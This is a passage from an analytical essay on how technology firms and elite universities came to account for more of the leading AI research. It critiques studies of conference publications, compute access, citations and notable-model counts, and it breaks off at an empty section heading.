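Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that firms may have moved researchers into AI from other fields, a problem that placebo tests can't detect. If Google moves researchers from databases to deep learning, it publishes fewer papers at a comparison conference and more at an AI conference. The forecast is then too low and the estimated effect too large. They reply that firms were publishing less research overall, so growth in AI went against the trend. That makes the growth more striking, but it doesn't rule out transfers, because firms that were cutting back elsewhere might well have moved people into AI.

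To connect the shift with deep learning, the study compared the words in abstracts from 2012 to 2018 at AAAI, a general AI conference. It used a standard score called TF-IDF, which is high for a word that appears often in one abstract but rarely in the others. Terms such as "convolutional neural network" scored higher for technology firms than for either elite universities or those ranked 301 to 500. Firms and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often, while the lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and older methods, such as support vector machines. Abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave similar results. So firms concentrated on the kind of research that needs the most compute. But the comparison doesn't show why the lower-ranked universities did less of it, since they may have lacked people with the right training as well as compute.

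Their most direct test of compute is less informative. It uses OpenAI's estimates of the compute used to train the best-known models of each year. When that figure rises by one standard deviation, firms have 29 more papers per conference and elite universities have 4 more. But the measure has only one value per year for the whole field, so anything else that grew quickly between 2012 and 2019, such as salaries for AI researchers, would have fitted the same pattern fairly well.

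### Who counts as elite

Fractional counting, the better test of displacement, cuts the top 50 universities' gain by more than half. It also shows clear losses in the next two bands, which makes the result look more unequal. Firms gained 26 papers per conference per year, the top 50 universities gained 18.3, and the other four bands together lost 31.

The choice of ranking matters just as much. With the US News global ranking in place of QS, the top 50 gained only 19.0 papers by whole counting, and universities ranked 51 to 100 also gained. The two rankings evidently put different universities in the top 50, and neither ranks AI departments. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) lists the ten universities with the most AI papers since 2012, and several of them, including Georgia Tech, Beihang University and Sun Yat-sen University,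 were outside the QS top 50 in 2018. In this literature, an "elite" university is one with a high overall reputation, which is a rough guide to its strength in AI or how many GPUs it has.

Applying a 2018 ranking to earlier years is also a problem, because a university might have climbed into the top 50 partly by doing well in deep learning, and its success would then count as a gain for the elite. Ahmed and Wahed tested this with the 2011 QS ranking, and the gain fell only from 40.2 to 36.9, so the issue is minor for universities. They did not run the same test for companies, though the 2018 Fortune list has the same problem, since it includes companies such as Facebook and Tencent because they had become very large by then. The estimate for all firms avoids this problem and is about as high.

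The steadiest university result is the loss for those ranked 201 to 300, which is between 12 and 15 papers in every version.

### What "crowded out" means at a growing conference

Ahmed and Wahed conclude that firms and elite universities crowded out lower-ranked universities. Their estimates compare each AI conference with a forecast for a conference of the same size. Because AI conferences were growing fast, the estimates don't show that lower-ranked universities published fewer papers than before.

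Suppose an AI conference grows by 400 papers. The model's β for universities ranked 201 to 300 is 0.126, so it predicts that they will contribute about 50 more papers. If they fall 14 short of that, they still publish 36 more than before, so they have not been pushed out in the ordinary sense. A conference also has no fixed number of places for which a Google paper and a paper from a mid-ranked university must compete. To show crowding out in the strict sense, one would want to know how many papers each group submitted and how many the conference rejected, but Ahmed and Wahed had data only on published papers.

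The control for conference size causes a more serious problem. It is linear, so it assumes that each extra paper at a conference raises a given group's output by the same fraction of a paper. The calculation below uses the published averages and coefficients to show what happens if an AI conference grows by 400 papers and every group keeps its average share.

| Group | Average share of papers | Extra papers at a constant share | Extra papers the control allows for | Apparent effect |
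|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 technology firms | 12.3% | 49 | 28 | +21 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 35.3% | 141 | 113 | +28 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 10.6% | 42 | 50 | −8 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 11.7% | 47 | 62 | −15 |

No group's share has changed in this example, yet the model would estimate gains for the technology firms and elite universities and losses for the others, the same signs as in the published results. The example is rough because the averages include AI conferences after 2012, which inflates the technology firms' share, and the figure of 400 is only an illustration. The model's hidden trends may also absorb some of the error. But the example shows that the estimate for elite universities could be positive even if their share of papers didn't rise.

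The coefficients suggest a different reading. As conferences in other parts of computer science grew, a larger share of the added papers came from lower-ranked universities, which reduced the top universities' share. AI conferences may have grown without this shift. If so, lower-ranked universities missed an opportunity in AI that they had in other fields. That is still a form of inequality, but a milder one than "crowded out" implies.

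Plain shares avoid the problem, and they show a clear rise for firms. Ahmed and Wahed plot the share of papers at each conference with an author from a firm. That share rose at all ten AI conferences, while the other conferences showed no consistent trend. Before 2012, the average share was similar for the two kinds of conference. For universities, they plot shares only among deep learning papers, and most groups' shares stayed roughly level. The evidence that universities diverged therefore depends largely on the model, unlike the evidence that firms' share rose.

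### Other counts

Frank and colleagues had already pointed to growing concentration in 2019, in a study of citation networks that Ahmed and Wahed cite. Färber and Tampakis later sorted about 77,000 AI papers, published in journals and conferences between 2012 and 2021, by their authors' affiliations. Universities alone wrote about 72,000, companies alone about 1,500, and the two together about 3,800, so companies appeared on 7%. At five major AI conferences, the same method puts the share at 18.5%. Both figures are probably too low, because more than half of the authors in the database had no recorded affiliation. A paper by a professor and a Google engineer whose affiliation was missing would count as purely academic.

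Output was also very uneven within each group. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook wrote 37% of the company-only papers, and most other companies had only a few each. Nearly 4,000 universities published at least one paper. Their median was four, but four universities had more than 500 each. Such skew is common in science, and a single total for a decade can't show whether it was growing.

The top conferences publish a small share of AI papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Universities produced 68.1% of those with a known affiliation, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. In the United States, industry's share was about a quarter. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined five conferences that published 12,026 papers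 in 2024, which would be less than 5% of the total. The shift that Ahmed and Wahed describe therefore concerns a small, prestigious part of AI publishing.

The most detailed counts are for natural language processing (NLP). In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 NLP papers for authors from the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with such an author rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. It grew fastest at the leading venues. At EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, it rose from 3% in 2013–2015 to about a quarter in 2019–2021.

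These figures understate the role of firms, because a list of companies on one stock exchange can miss private ones such as OpenAI. Abdalla and colleagues also looked up the CVs of 681 authors from the 2022 meeting of ACL, another leading NLP conference, choosing one author at random from each paper. About 30% had a company affiliation. The share of papers with at least one such author must be higher, although some people may have changed jobs between writing the paper and updating their CV. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) supports a higher figure. It counted authors from any company and found them on less than 25% of papers every year from 2002 to 2018, then on 36% in 2022. The two studies report different levels because they define company affiliation differently, but both show a steep rise in the few years before 2022.

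Firms rarely publish alone in NLP either. Of the 16,226 papers in that count with an industry author, only 1,574 (about 10%) had no academic author.

### A slowdown in the early 2020s

The rise does not seem to have continued. In NLP, the share of papers with an industry author peaked in 2022, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, whose data run to 2024. Counts of joint work and of funding also point to a slowdown:

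- *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of joint papers at leading conferences was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then cooled in 2022 and 2023.
- *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looked at funding instead of authorship. Industry had funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998 and 11% in 2020, but the figure fell to 9% in 2022.

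Any one of these changes could be an artefact of how the researchers classified papers, but together they make it fairly likely that firms' share of papers at the top venues stopped growing between 2020 and 2022. It is less clear whether the share has fallen much since then, because the funding figures stop in 2022 and the figures for joint work stop in 2023. Extending Ahmed and Wahed's trend beyond 2019 would probably have overestimated the growth in firms' share.

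Firms can publish more papers even as their share falls. The conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024 (the 2014 figure leaves out one conference, which did not meet that year). If a conference doubles in size and the firms' share drops from 30% to 25%, the number of papers from firms still rises by two thirds. The shares alone don't show whether universities' output simply grew faster or firms started to keep more of their results to themselves, which would lower their share of papers without making them less important to the field.

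Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, provide more recent data. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 preprints from the AI section of the arXiv server. The yearly number rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025, and universities remained the largest source throughout. In every major subfield, the number of joint papers by universities and companies was well below what would be expected if authors formed teams at random.

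They read this as a sign of a continuing divide, but the baseline is very high. If 80% of authors worked at universities and formed random teams of five, 67% of papers would be joint. Researchers mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so almost any field would fall short. The trend would be more informative than the share of joint papers at one time, and the conference data suggest that joint work levelled off.

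Most later counts sort papers by sector but not by university rank. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that 82% of the university-affiliated machine learning papers in its sample came from the QS top 50, but a single figure from one sample can't be compared with the results for 2000 to 2019. Nobody seems to have repeated the count by rank for the years after 2019, so universities ranked 201 to 500 may have fallen further behind since then, or they may have caught up.

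## Is computing power the cause?

People who blame the compute divide for changes in AI research often make three claims at once. The narrowest is that access to compute determines who can do compute-heavy research. A broader claim is that compute brings influence, in the form of citations and awards. The broadest is that unequal access to compute explains why firms, and perhaps top-ranked universities, increased their presence at AI conferences after 2012.

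There is strong evidence that published papers using more compute tend to be slightly more influential, though many influential papers use little hardware. Compute probably also contributed to the institutional shift, but it grew at the same time as firms' hiring, data and commercial interest in AI, and the available studies don't separate these causes.

### Who does compute-heavy research

A group with four H100s can't train a frontier model, however good its ideas are, but it is less obvious that access to hardware divides researchers doing more ordinary work.

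*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021. Teams with an author from industry used hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, while some had hardware similar to that of academics. The sample size is unclear. A figure caption mentions 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, and the researchers could work out the training compute for only 109 models.

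The pattern is similar in NLP, where Chen and colleagues found that papers with an industry author were more likely to be in the top fifth of their year by hardware. Industry papers still had more hardware after the researchers adjusted for year, conference and topic, so the gap isn't only due to firms choosing topics that need more compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues also asked whether academics' share of research falls where compute matters more. They took the 25 largest machine learning subfields in OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in about 1.2 million abstracts. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. The fall was larger in natural language processing (2.43%) and language modelling (2.76%).

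This is a correlation, and it could arise even if compute kept nobody out. Suppose that in some subfield every academic abstract contains one compute word and every company abstract contains two. If companies' share of the papers grows from 10% to 30% for any reason, the average rises from 1.1 compute words per abstract to 1.3, and the academic share falls from 90% to 70%. In that case, the companies' arrival caused the extra compute words. This probably happened to some extent, because compute words grew by 33.0% in industry abstracts and 17.8% in academic ones. But the growth in academic abstracts shows that this doesn't explain the whole increase.

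A third factor could also drive both trends. For instance, machine translation became a valuable product, which gave firms a reason to publish more on it and to train larger models. The word list is also crude, since it includes "size", "memory", "days" and "engineering". Besiroglu and colleagues report that the pattern held after reasonable changes to the list, but that doesn't show which trend caused the other.

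Most published research does not use much computing power. In Hao and colleagues' study of foundation models, only papers on pre-training, the initial training of a model on broad data, used significantly more GPUs than the others. These papers made up 13.3% of the total. Among the NLP papers from 2025 that reported how many GPUs they used, 11.7% used nine or more. These shares may be low partly because so few groups can afford such experiments.

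More chips alone would not open this research to everyone. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that training a large model means splitting it over many chips and dealing with hardware failures, which firms leave to dedicated engineers, while PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams. Access to a national facility can help an academic team train larger models. Among academically led teams, the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) that Besiroglu and colleagues found was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model that the team trained on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputers. That run used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model.

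### Compute and citations

Hao and colleagues tested whether compute correlates with influence by comparing the hardware used for foundation model papers with the papers' citations. They searched 34,828 accepted papers for ones on foundation models and used a language model to extract the hardware details. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, recruiting them through university email lists and social media. The survey showed that papers often omit the number of GPUs used. Respondents gave this number for 288 of the 312 papers, but human readers found a number in only 172 of the PDFs, and the language model found one in 116.

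Citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with the total speed of the hardware. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation, networks and other institutional resources probably explain part of this. A few highly cited papers also raise the averages substantially, since the mean was 40 citations per paper and the median was eight.

Researchers who studied eight conferences conclude that compute makes publication at a top conference more likely, but the evidence is thin. Only ICLR, a machine learning conference, released its rejected and withdrawn papers. The 613 of these on foundation models used less hardware on average than accepted ones, but the distributions of hardware use were very similar.

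Chen and colleagues' study of 13,921 NLP papers from 2020 to 2025 is a more careful test. They first annotated 400 papers by hand. Two people read 120 of these independently and agreed on the exact GPU model in 91% of cases and on the number of GPUs in 88%. A language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, then extracted the same details. Its F1 score, which falls when a program misses correct answers or gives wrong ones, was 0.93 for GPU names and 0.88 for name and number together. Chen and colleagues considered this reliable enough to use the model on the full collection.

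They then gave each paper one figure for its hardware:

capability = the largest value of (number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU) among the paper's set-ups

A paper that used eight A100s for training and one for testing would count as using 8 × 312, or 2,496, teraFLOP per second. Including only the largest set-up avoids counting the same machines twice.

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of all reported capability, 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. The group would get 20% of citations if hardware made no difference, so it received about 1.35 to 1.6 times its proportionate share. Chen and colleagues instead compare the group's share of hardware with its shares of citations and awards, and say that resources are much more concentrated than impact. That comparison is misleading because they selected the group for its hardware,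 so its share of hardware was bound to be high. The most cited fifth of papers would likewise have a large share of citations.

In this top group, 14.5% of papers were among the most cited 10% for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the rest. The other papers still made up roughly 70% of the highly cited ones because there were four times as many of them.

Papers with more hardware might do better only because they have popular topics or large teams. Chen and colleagues therefore ran regressions that compared papers within the same year and conference and adjusted for topic, team size and the number of organisations. The citation results cover 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, which were old enough to have collected citations. The award result covers 5,357 papers.

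| Outcome | Change with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|
| Citation percentile among NLP papers on the same topic from the same year | +3.5 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8) |
| OpenAlex citation percentile, normalised by field | +1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.0) |
| Expected number of citations | +61% |
| Chance of being in the most cited 10% | +3.8 points |
| Chance of an award | +0.9 points (p = 0.056) |

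A gain of 3.5 points would move an average paper from the middle of its topic to slightly above it. At that rate, a gain of ten points would take about 700 times the hardware. Adding hardware to the model also raised R², the share of variation in citation percentile that the model explains, by only 0.0042.

The 61% is compatible with such a small gain because percentiles and citation counts measure different things. Moving up one percentile can add far more citations near the top than in the middle, and a few hugely cited papers have a large effect on the expected count. The results suggest that hardware makes little difference to a typical paper but matters more for the chance of a big success. A rise of 3.8 percentage points in the chance of reaching the top 10% is an increase of more than a third.

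These results don't show that having more GPUs caused the additional citations. Successful groups have more GPUs and would attract attention anyway, which makes the effect look too large. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' and institutions' records in a slightly smaller sample, the gain fell from 3.1 points to 2.7. Comparing papers only within topics can make the effect look too small, because it leaves out any benefit from GPUs letting a group move from syntax into language modelling, where papers attract more interest.

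The data also have large gaps. Only 38.5% of the papers reported both the model and the number of GPUs used, and the data don't include how long the machines ran. A team that only queries a closed model online may report no hardware, even though its results depend on a lot of the provider's compute.

Looking only at accepted papers can also understate the disadvantage of having few GPUs. If reviewers want good ideas and extensive experiments, a paper with few experiments needs an especially good idea to be accepted. Accepted papers that used little hardware would then have better ideas on average, which would offset some of their disadvantage in citations. The data also leave out rejected papers and projects that nobody attempted because they couldn't get the hardware. The small citation effect among accepted papers therefore can't show how much research a lack of compute prevented.

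### What researchers say holds them back

One way to learn about missing projects is to ask researchers. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed American AI researchers in spring and summer 2022. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and about two thirds of those who finished worked at universities.

Most respondents were more concerned about people and data than about compute. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack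 of compute.

Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics had spent less money on compute, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the GPU-hours used for their most compute-intensive project. But an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, so industry may still have done more computing. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions.

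The people who had used the most compute were the exception. They worried most about not having enough, and the academics among them worried more than any other group. This fits the idea that compute determines who can do compute-heavy research, since the people who feel the constraint are the ones doing that research.

People may, however, choose projects to fit the hardware they have. A student who wanted to train language models but had only two GPUs might choose another subject, and years later truthfully say that her main problem is finding good collaborators. Gelles and colleagues themselves suggest that self-selection may explain why researchers who use more compute are more concerned about it. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

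This reply weakens the survey as evidence that compute doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that a lack of compute was the reason people avoided large models. Many researchers prefer theory or small experiments, and the same respondent said there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Still, over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because of insufficient compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. The survey cannot count ideas that people dismissed before thinking of them as projects.

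The sample is also a concern, because the responses amount to under 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the contact lists, and the academics on those lists had already published at a leading conference or journal. The survey is also old. Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers about foundation models at the eight conferences they studied rose from about 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Gelles and colleagues concluded that compute constrained only a small minority of AI researchers, but that minority has probably grown since the survey.

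### Other explanations for the shift

An explanation of the institutional shift has to account for its timing and for why it appeared in AI but not consistently in the rest of computer science. Compute explains both fairly well, and firms' publications rose above Ahmed and Wahed's forecast just as large GPU runs became common. But firms were also changing in other ways.

Professors moving from universities to firms could raise firms' share of papers without any effect from compute. When a professor leaves a university for Google, her later papers count as Google's, even if she runs the same experiments on the same number of GPUs. The university also loses the students she would have trained. Gofman and Jin have studied AI professors who left for industry, and Gelles and colleagues cite Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) on the tendency of top deep learning academics to move to firms.

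Compute may be one of the reasons researchers leave academia. Besiroglu and colleagues list it alongside salaries and private datasets as something firms can offer academics, and in Gelles and colleagues' survey, heavy users of compute were more likely to consider it an important factor in leaving. If a professor moves mainly to get more GPUs, her departure is one way compute shifts research toward firms. If she moves for a higher salary, the salary is a separate cause, but counts of departures can't distinguish the two cases.

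Private data is another possible cause. Large technology companies have records of searches, purchases and conversations that outsiders can't use. In economics, *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* studied the gradual opening of centres where American researchers can use confidential census data, and found that access helped applied economists publish more policy-relevant articles in top journals. But private data can't explain the start of deep learning's rise, because ImageNet was public and the team that won its 2012 competition was at a university. Private data may have mattered more later, when firms built products that collected data from their users.

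Prestige is a better explanation for the gains of top-ranked universities than for those of firms. Famous departments attract strong students, grants and corporate partners, as Merton's account of cumulative advantage would predict. But these departments were famous before 2012, so prestige alone can't explain a change that began then. Prestige could have become more valuable if firms with money and GPUs preferred to work with well-known departments, in which case both prestige and compute would have contributed to the change.

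Commercial interest is probably the most serious rival explanation because its timing is so similar. Once deep learning worked well on images, speech and translation, firms had a reason to spend heavily on AI research, and that money paid for salaries and data as well as chips. Academics, as Besiroglu and colleagues note, study a wider range of questions, and many of those don't need much compute. Some of the shift would therefore have happened even if universities had had as many GPUs as Google, because firms had decided to do more AI research.

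The keyword results allow a very rough estimate of compute's effect. If the whole association were causal, each 10% rise in compute words would reduce the academic-only share by 1.73%, and the growth in compute words between 2012 and 2021 would account for a fall of about 3% to 6%. This is small compared with the rise in large technology companies' share of EMNLP papers, from 3% to about a quarter. The comparison is loose, because OpenAlex includes many publications from outside the leading conferences and word counts measure compute poorly, but it does not support the view that compute explains most of the shift.

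### When researchers gained or lost compute

The best way to separate the effect of compute from the effects of talent and money is to find cases in which researchers gained or lost access to compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. The clearest cases come from other sciences.

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) studied 711 projects at XSEDE, a programme that gave American researchers time on supercomputers. A committee first decided how much computing each project would need if supply were unlimited. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter XSEDE used a formula to reduce the allocations. Two projects with the same needs could get different amounts because one applied in a busier quarter.

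A 10% larger allocation led to 15% more papers. This more than proportional return is surprising. It could arise because projects that fall slightly short of the computing they need can't finish, or because the comparison didn't remove every difference between projects. The extra computing also led researchers to newer and less popular topics. Their papers appeared in journals of the same quality but received fewer citations, and Boudou and McKeon suspect the reason is that unfamiliar topics have smaller audiences. If that also happens in AI, citation studies will miss some of the benefit of compute, because it lets people do work that few others are ready to build on.

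In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) studied the arrival of the first digital computers at 184 American universities between 1951 and 1969. The machines were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart, depending on donations and special grants. New York University had a UNIVAC I in 1952, while the University of Chicago received the same model as a gift in 1958. Remote access was rare, so researchers mostly had to use whatever computers their own university owned.

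Universities that bought computers may have been growing anyway. To separate the effect of computers from that growth, Aldighieri and Malpassi compared subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation in the early 1940s with other subjects at the same university. They then compared that difference with the same difference at universities still waiting for a computer. Ten years after a university installed a computer, the calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences had gained about 15% in output and 22% in citations per paper relative to the others. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%.

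This study is good evidence that unequal access to computing can change which universities produce influential research, at least for a time. The gains were largest where scientists already knew how to solve a problem but couldn't do the calculations. Deep learning was arguably in that position around 2012, since its slowness was a well-known objection to it. But getting a first computer is a much bigger change than going from four GPUs to forty. The study also compares only universities, so it provides little evidence about firms.

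A weaker comparison found no benefit in computer science. *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2015) measured how efficiently universities turned their resources into research. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), the study divided 212 institutions by whether they had one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Those that had one were more efficient in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history, but not in computer science or economics. History seems unlikely to depend much on supercomputers, so having one may partly be a sign of a well-run or wealthy university. The computer science result is also more than a decade old, which makes it weak evidence about the present.

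American export controls have restricted Chinese AI developers' access to compute since October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how these developers adapted with more efficient models and software. DeepSeek, for example, built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules of the time. A conference study, *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, reports that AI benchmark performance improved after successive rounds of restrictions.

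DeepSeek's success under the chip restrictions shows that a capable developer can make up for some lost compute. It doesn't show that the restrictions helped or that compute was unimportant, because AI benchmark scores were rising quickly in any case and Chinese developers might have done better with unrestricted chips. But DeepSeek could still buy powerful GPUs and had engineers who could rewrite its software to get more out of them, so its success is weak evidence of what a university group with four GPUs could do.

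## How much of the leading work does industry produce?

Companies now produce almost all of the leading AI models but a much smaller share of the most-cited research papers. Most counts from the 2020s put their share of leading models above 80%, and several put it above 90%.

### The shares up to 2022

In a short 2023 article in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson of MIT first examined what goes into AI research. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Life science companies recruited 30% to 40% of new PhDs over the same period, according to the researchers' later article for the Brookings Institution, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* Companies also hired AI professors away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate. In 2021, industry's models for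 ImageNet had on average 29 times as many parameters as universities' models. This is only a rough guide to the gap in compute, because the compute used in training also depends on the amount of data.

The article then measured industry's share of three kinds of output.

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences with at least one industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
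| The ten largest models of each year | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time holding the record on 20 benchmarks, alone or with a university | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

The 96% figure is a three-year average over ten models a year, or about 29 models out of 30, so it is less precise than it looks. Eastwood explains in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that "largest" means having the most parameters, but a larger model isn't always better. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

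The researchers published two versions of the benchmark figures. In the Brookings article, industry had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022, a much steeper rise than the one in *Science*. The two can both be right. If industry led 26% of the time in 2013 and 62% over the four years to 2016, it must have averaged about 74% from 2014 to 2016, assuming that each year counts equally. That would be a very sudden jump, but deep learning was taking over these benchmarks in those years. The later figures agree, so industry's dominance by 2022 is well supported, though the size of the increase depends on the starting year.

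The average also hides differences between tasks. In sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), universities held the record 77% of the time until 2017. From 2020, industry always held it, alone or with a university.

### The most compute-intensive models

Besiroglu and colleagues ranked models by training compute instead of parameters. They started with 650 notable models from the dataset that later grew into Epoch AI's database and kept those in the top quarter by compute relative to other models of the same period. University laboratories working alone produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone produced around 81% of them in 2022.

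The largest models were even harder for universities to build. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

A quarter of 650 is only about 160 models, spread over several decades, so the share for any short period depends on a small number of models. But a few misclassified models couldn't turn a stable share into a fall from 65% to 10%. The bigger limitation is that this series measures who trains large models, so a group without much compute can't appear in it, however good its work is.

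The most recent figures come from Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's data. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, companies alone produced 87 (91.6%), companies and universities together five, universities alone one, and other organisations two. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5.

### What makes a model notable

A count like this depends on what gets a model onto the list. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

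- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a task of genuine interest, usually a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical importance, or comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Two of these conditions are much easier for companies to meet than for universities. A university rarely runs a product with a million monthly users, and the $1 million cost condition is almost as hard for it to meet. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an H100, $1 million pays for about 333,000 hours, so a group with four H100s would need to run them continuously for nine and a half years to spend that much.

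Academic work qualifies most naturally through citations, and that has become harder. An earlier description of Epoch AI's database gave a threshold of 1,000 citations, and the current threshold is 5,000. The median foundation model paper in Hao and colleagues' study had eight. New models are at a particular disadvantage. When Stanford HAI took its data from Epoch AI on 12 February 2026, a model from the previous summer had had about half a year to collect citations, so the data might well be missing an academic model from 2025 that will eventually be famous.

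Epoch AI's way of finding models may increase the bias. Its staff follow the news and the releases of the main AI laboratories, and usually add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. So the share for the latest year probably overstates industry's lead somewhat, and later editions may revise it.

Besiroglu and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem. They left out models that qualified only because many people used them or because a company had deployed them somewhere important, such as Stable Diffusion and Codex. Industry still dominated the large models. As a rough check on the 2025 figures, if Epoch AI had missed ten university models and no company models, industry's share would still be 87 out of 105, or 83%. The criteria can therefore explain only a few percentage points of industry's lead.

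The list is more misleading for comparing companies because it counts releases, and OpenAI's 19 entries don't represent 19 separate advances. A company that puts out a new version every two months gets more entries than one that releases a single, better model each year.

### Joint models

The headline figure leaves out some university work because that work is counted in the joint category. Universities alone produced only one notable model in 2025, but Tsinghua University contributed to four and the University of Illinois to three. For instance, Epoch AI lists both Tsinghua and the Chinese company Z.ai as developers of GLM-4.6, an open-weight language model.

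As with papers, the result depends on the counting method. If each joint model counts in full for both sectors, companies contributed to 92 of the 95 models and universities to six. If it counts as half for each, companies get 89.5 models (94%) and universities get 3.5 (4%). Universities' share is tiny either way, but several times larger than if they were credited only with the one model they produced alone.

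Joint models from industry and academia mattered more in earlier years. Besiroglu and colleagues found that these have made up about 20% of large models since 2012, compared with single-digit percentages in the early 2000s. They suggest that joint projects may have helped industry become dominant, because academics used them to pass on knowledge or to move towards jobs at companies. If so, a university that shared credit for a joint model may later have lost the researcher who worked on it. The counts don't record how often that happened.

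It would also help to know who did what on each joint model, which the data don't record. A professor might have had the main idea while the company supplied the GPUs, or a company team might have done nearly everything with the help of one student intern.

### Ideas, theory and datasets

A count of models leaves out a lot of research by design. Epoch AI's database includes only trained machine learning systems, such as the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines to learn with artificial neurons. It excludes *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*, which Epoch AI considers historically significant, because that work has no trained model.

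Epoch AI also doesn't count *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as a notable model. The project used small models to study how results change with scale and did not try to set a record. A group with little compute can do this sort of work. Datasets don't count either, even though ImageNet made the 2012 breakthrough possible.

Companies develop new ideas as well as scaling up those from universities. The transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, came from researchers at Google in 2017, and companies started using it almost at once. Thompson contrasts AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and companies pay for clinical trials. He thinks AI research doesn't divide so neatly, because a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, so the basic research often needs the same expensive system as the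 product.

Citations are an imperfect measure of ideas, but they give a very different picture from the model counts. In Stanford HAI's data on the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, universities produced the most every year, while industry's number fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. By contrast, *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) reports that 82% of surveyed NLP researchers expected industry to produce the most-cited work.

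The count of six understates companies' role, though, because it excludes joint work with universities. Google appeared on seven of the top 100 papers from 2024, and Microsoft on five. Unless the two companies wrote several papers together, about half of those appearances must have been on papers with authors from other sectors. Citation counts for 2024 are also still changing. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) cites an earlier finding that AI papers with company authors get about twice as many citations as papers without them. That finding is consistent with the count of six, because a group can do well on average and still have few papers at the very top.

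Still, the number of papers fell from 19 to six while industry's share of notable models kept growing. This may be because universities' ideas became more influential, or because companies stopped publishing some of their best ideas.

### What companies don't publish

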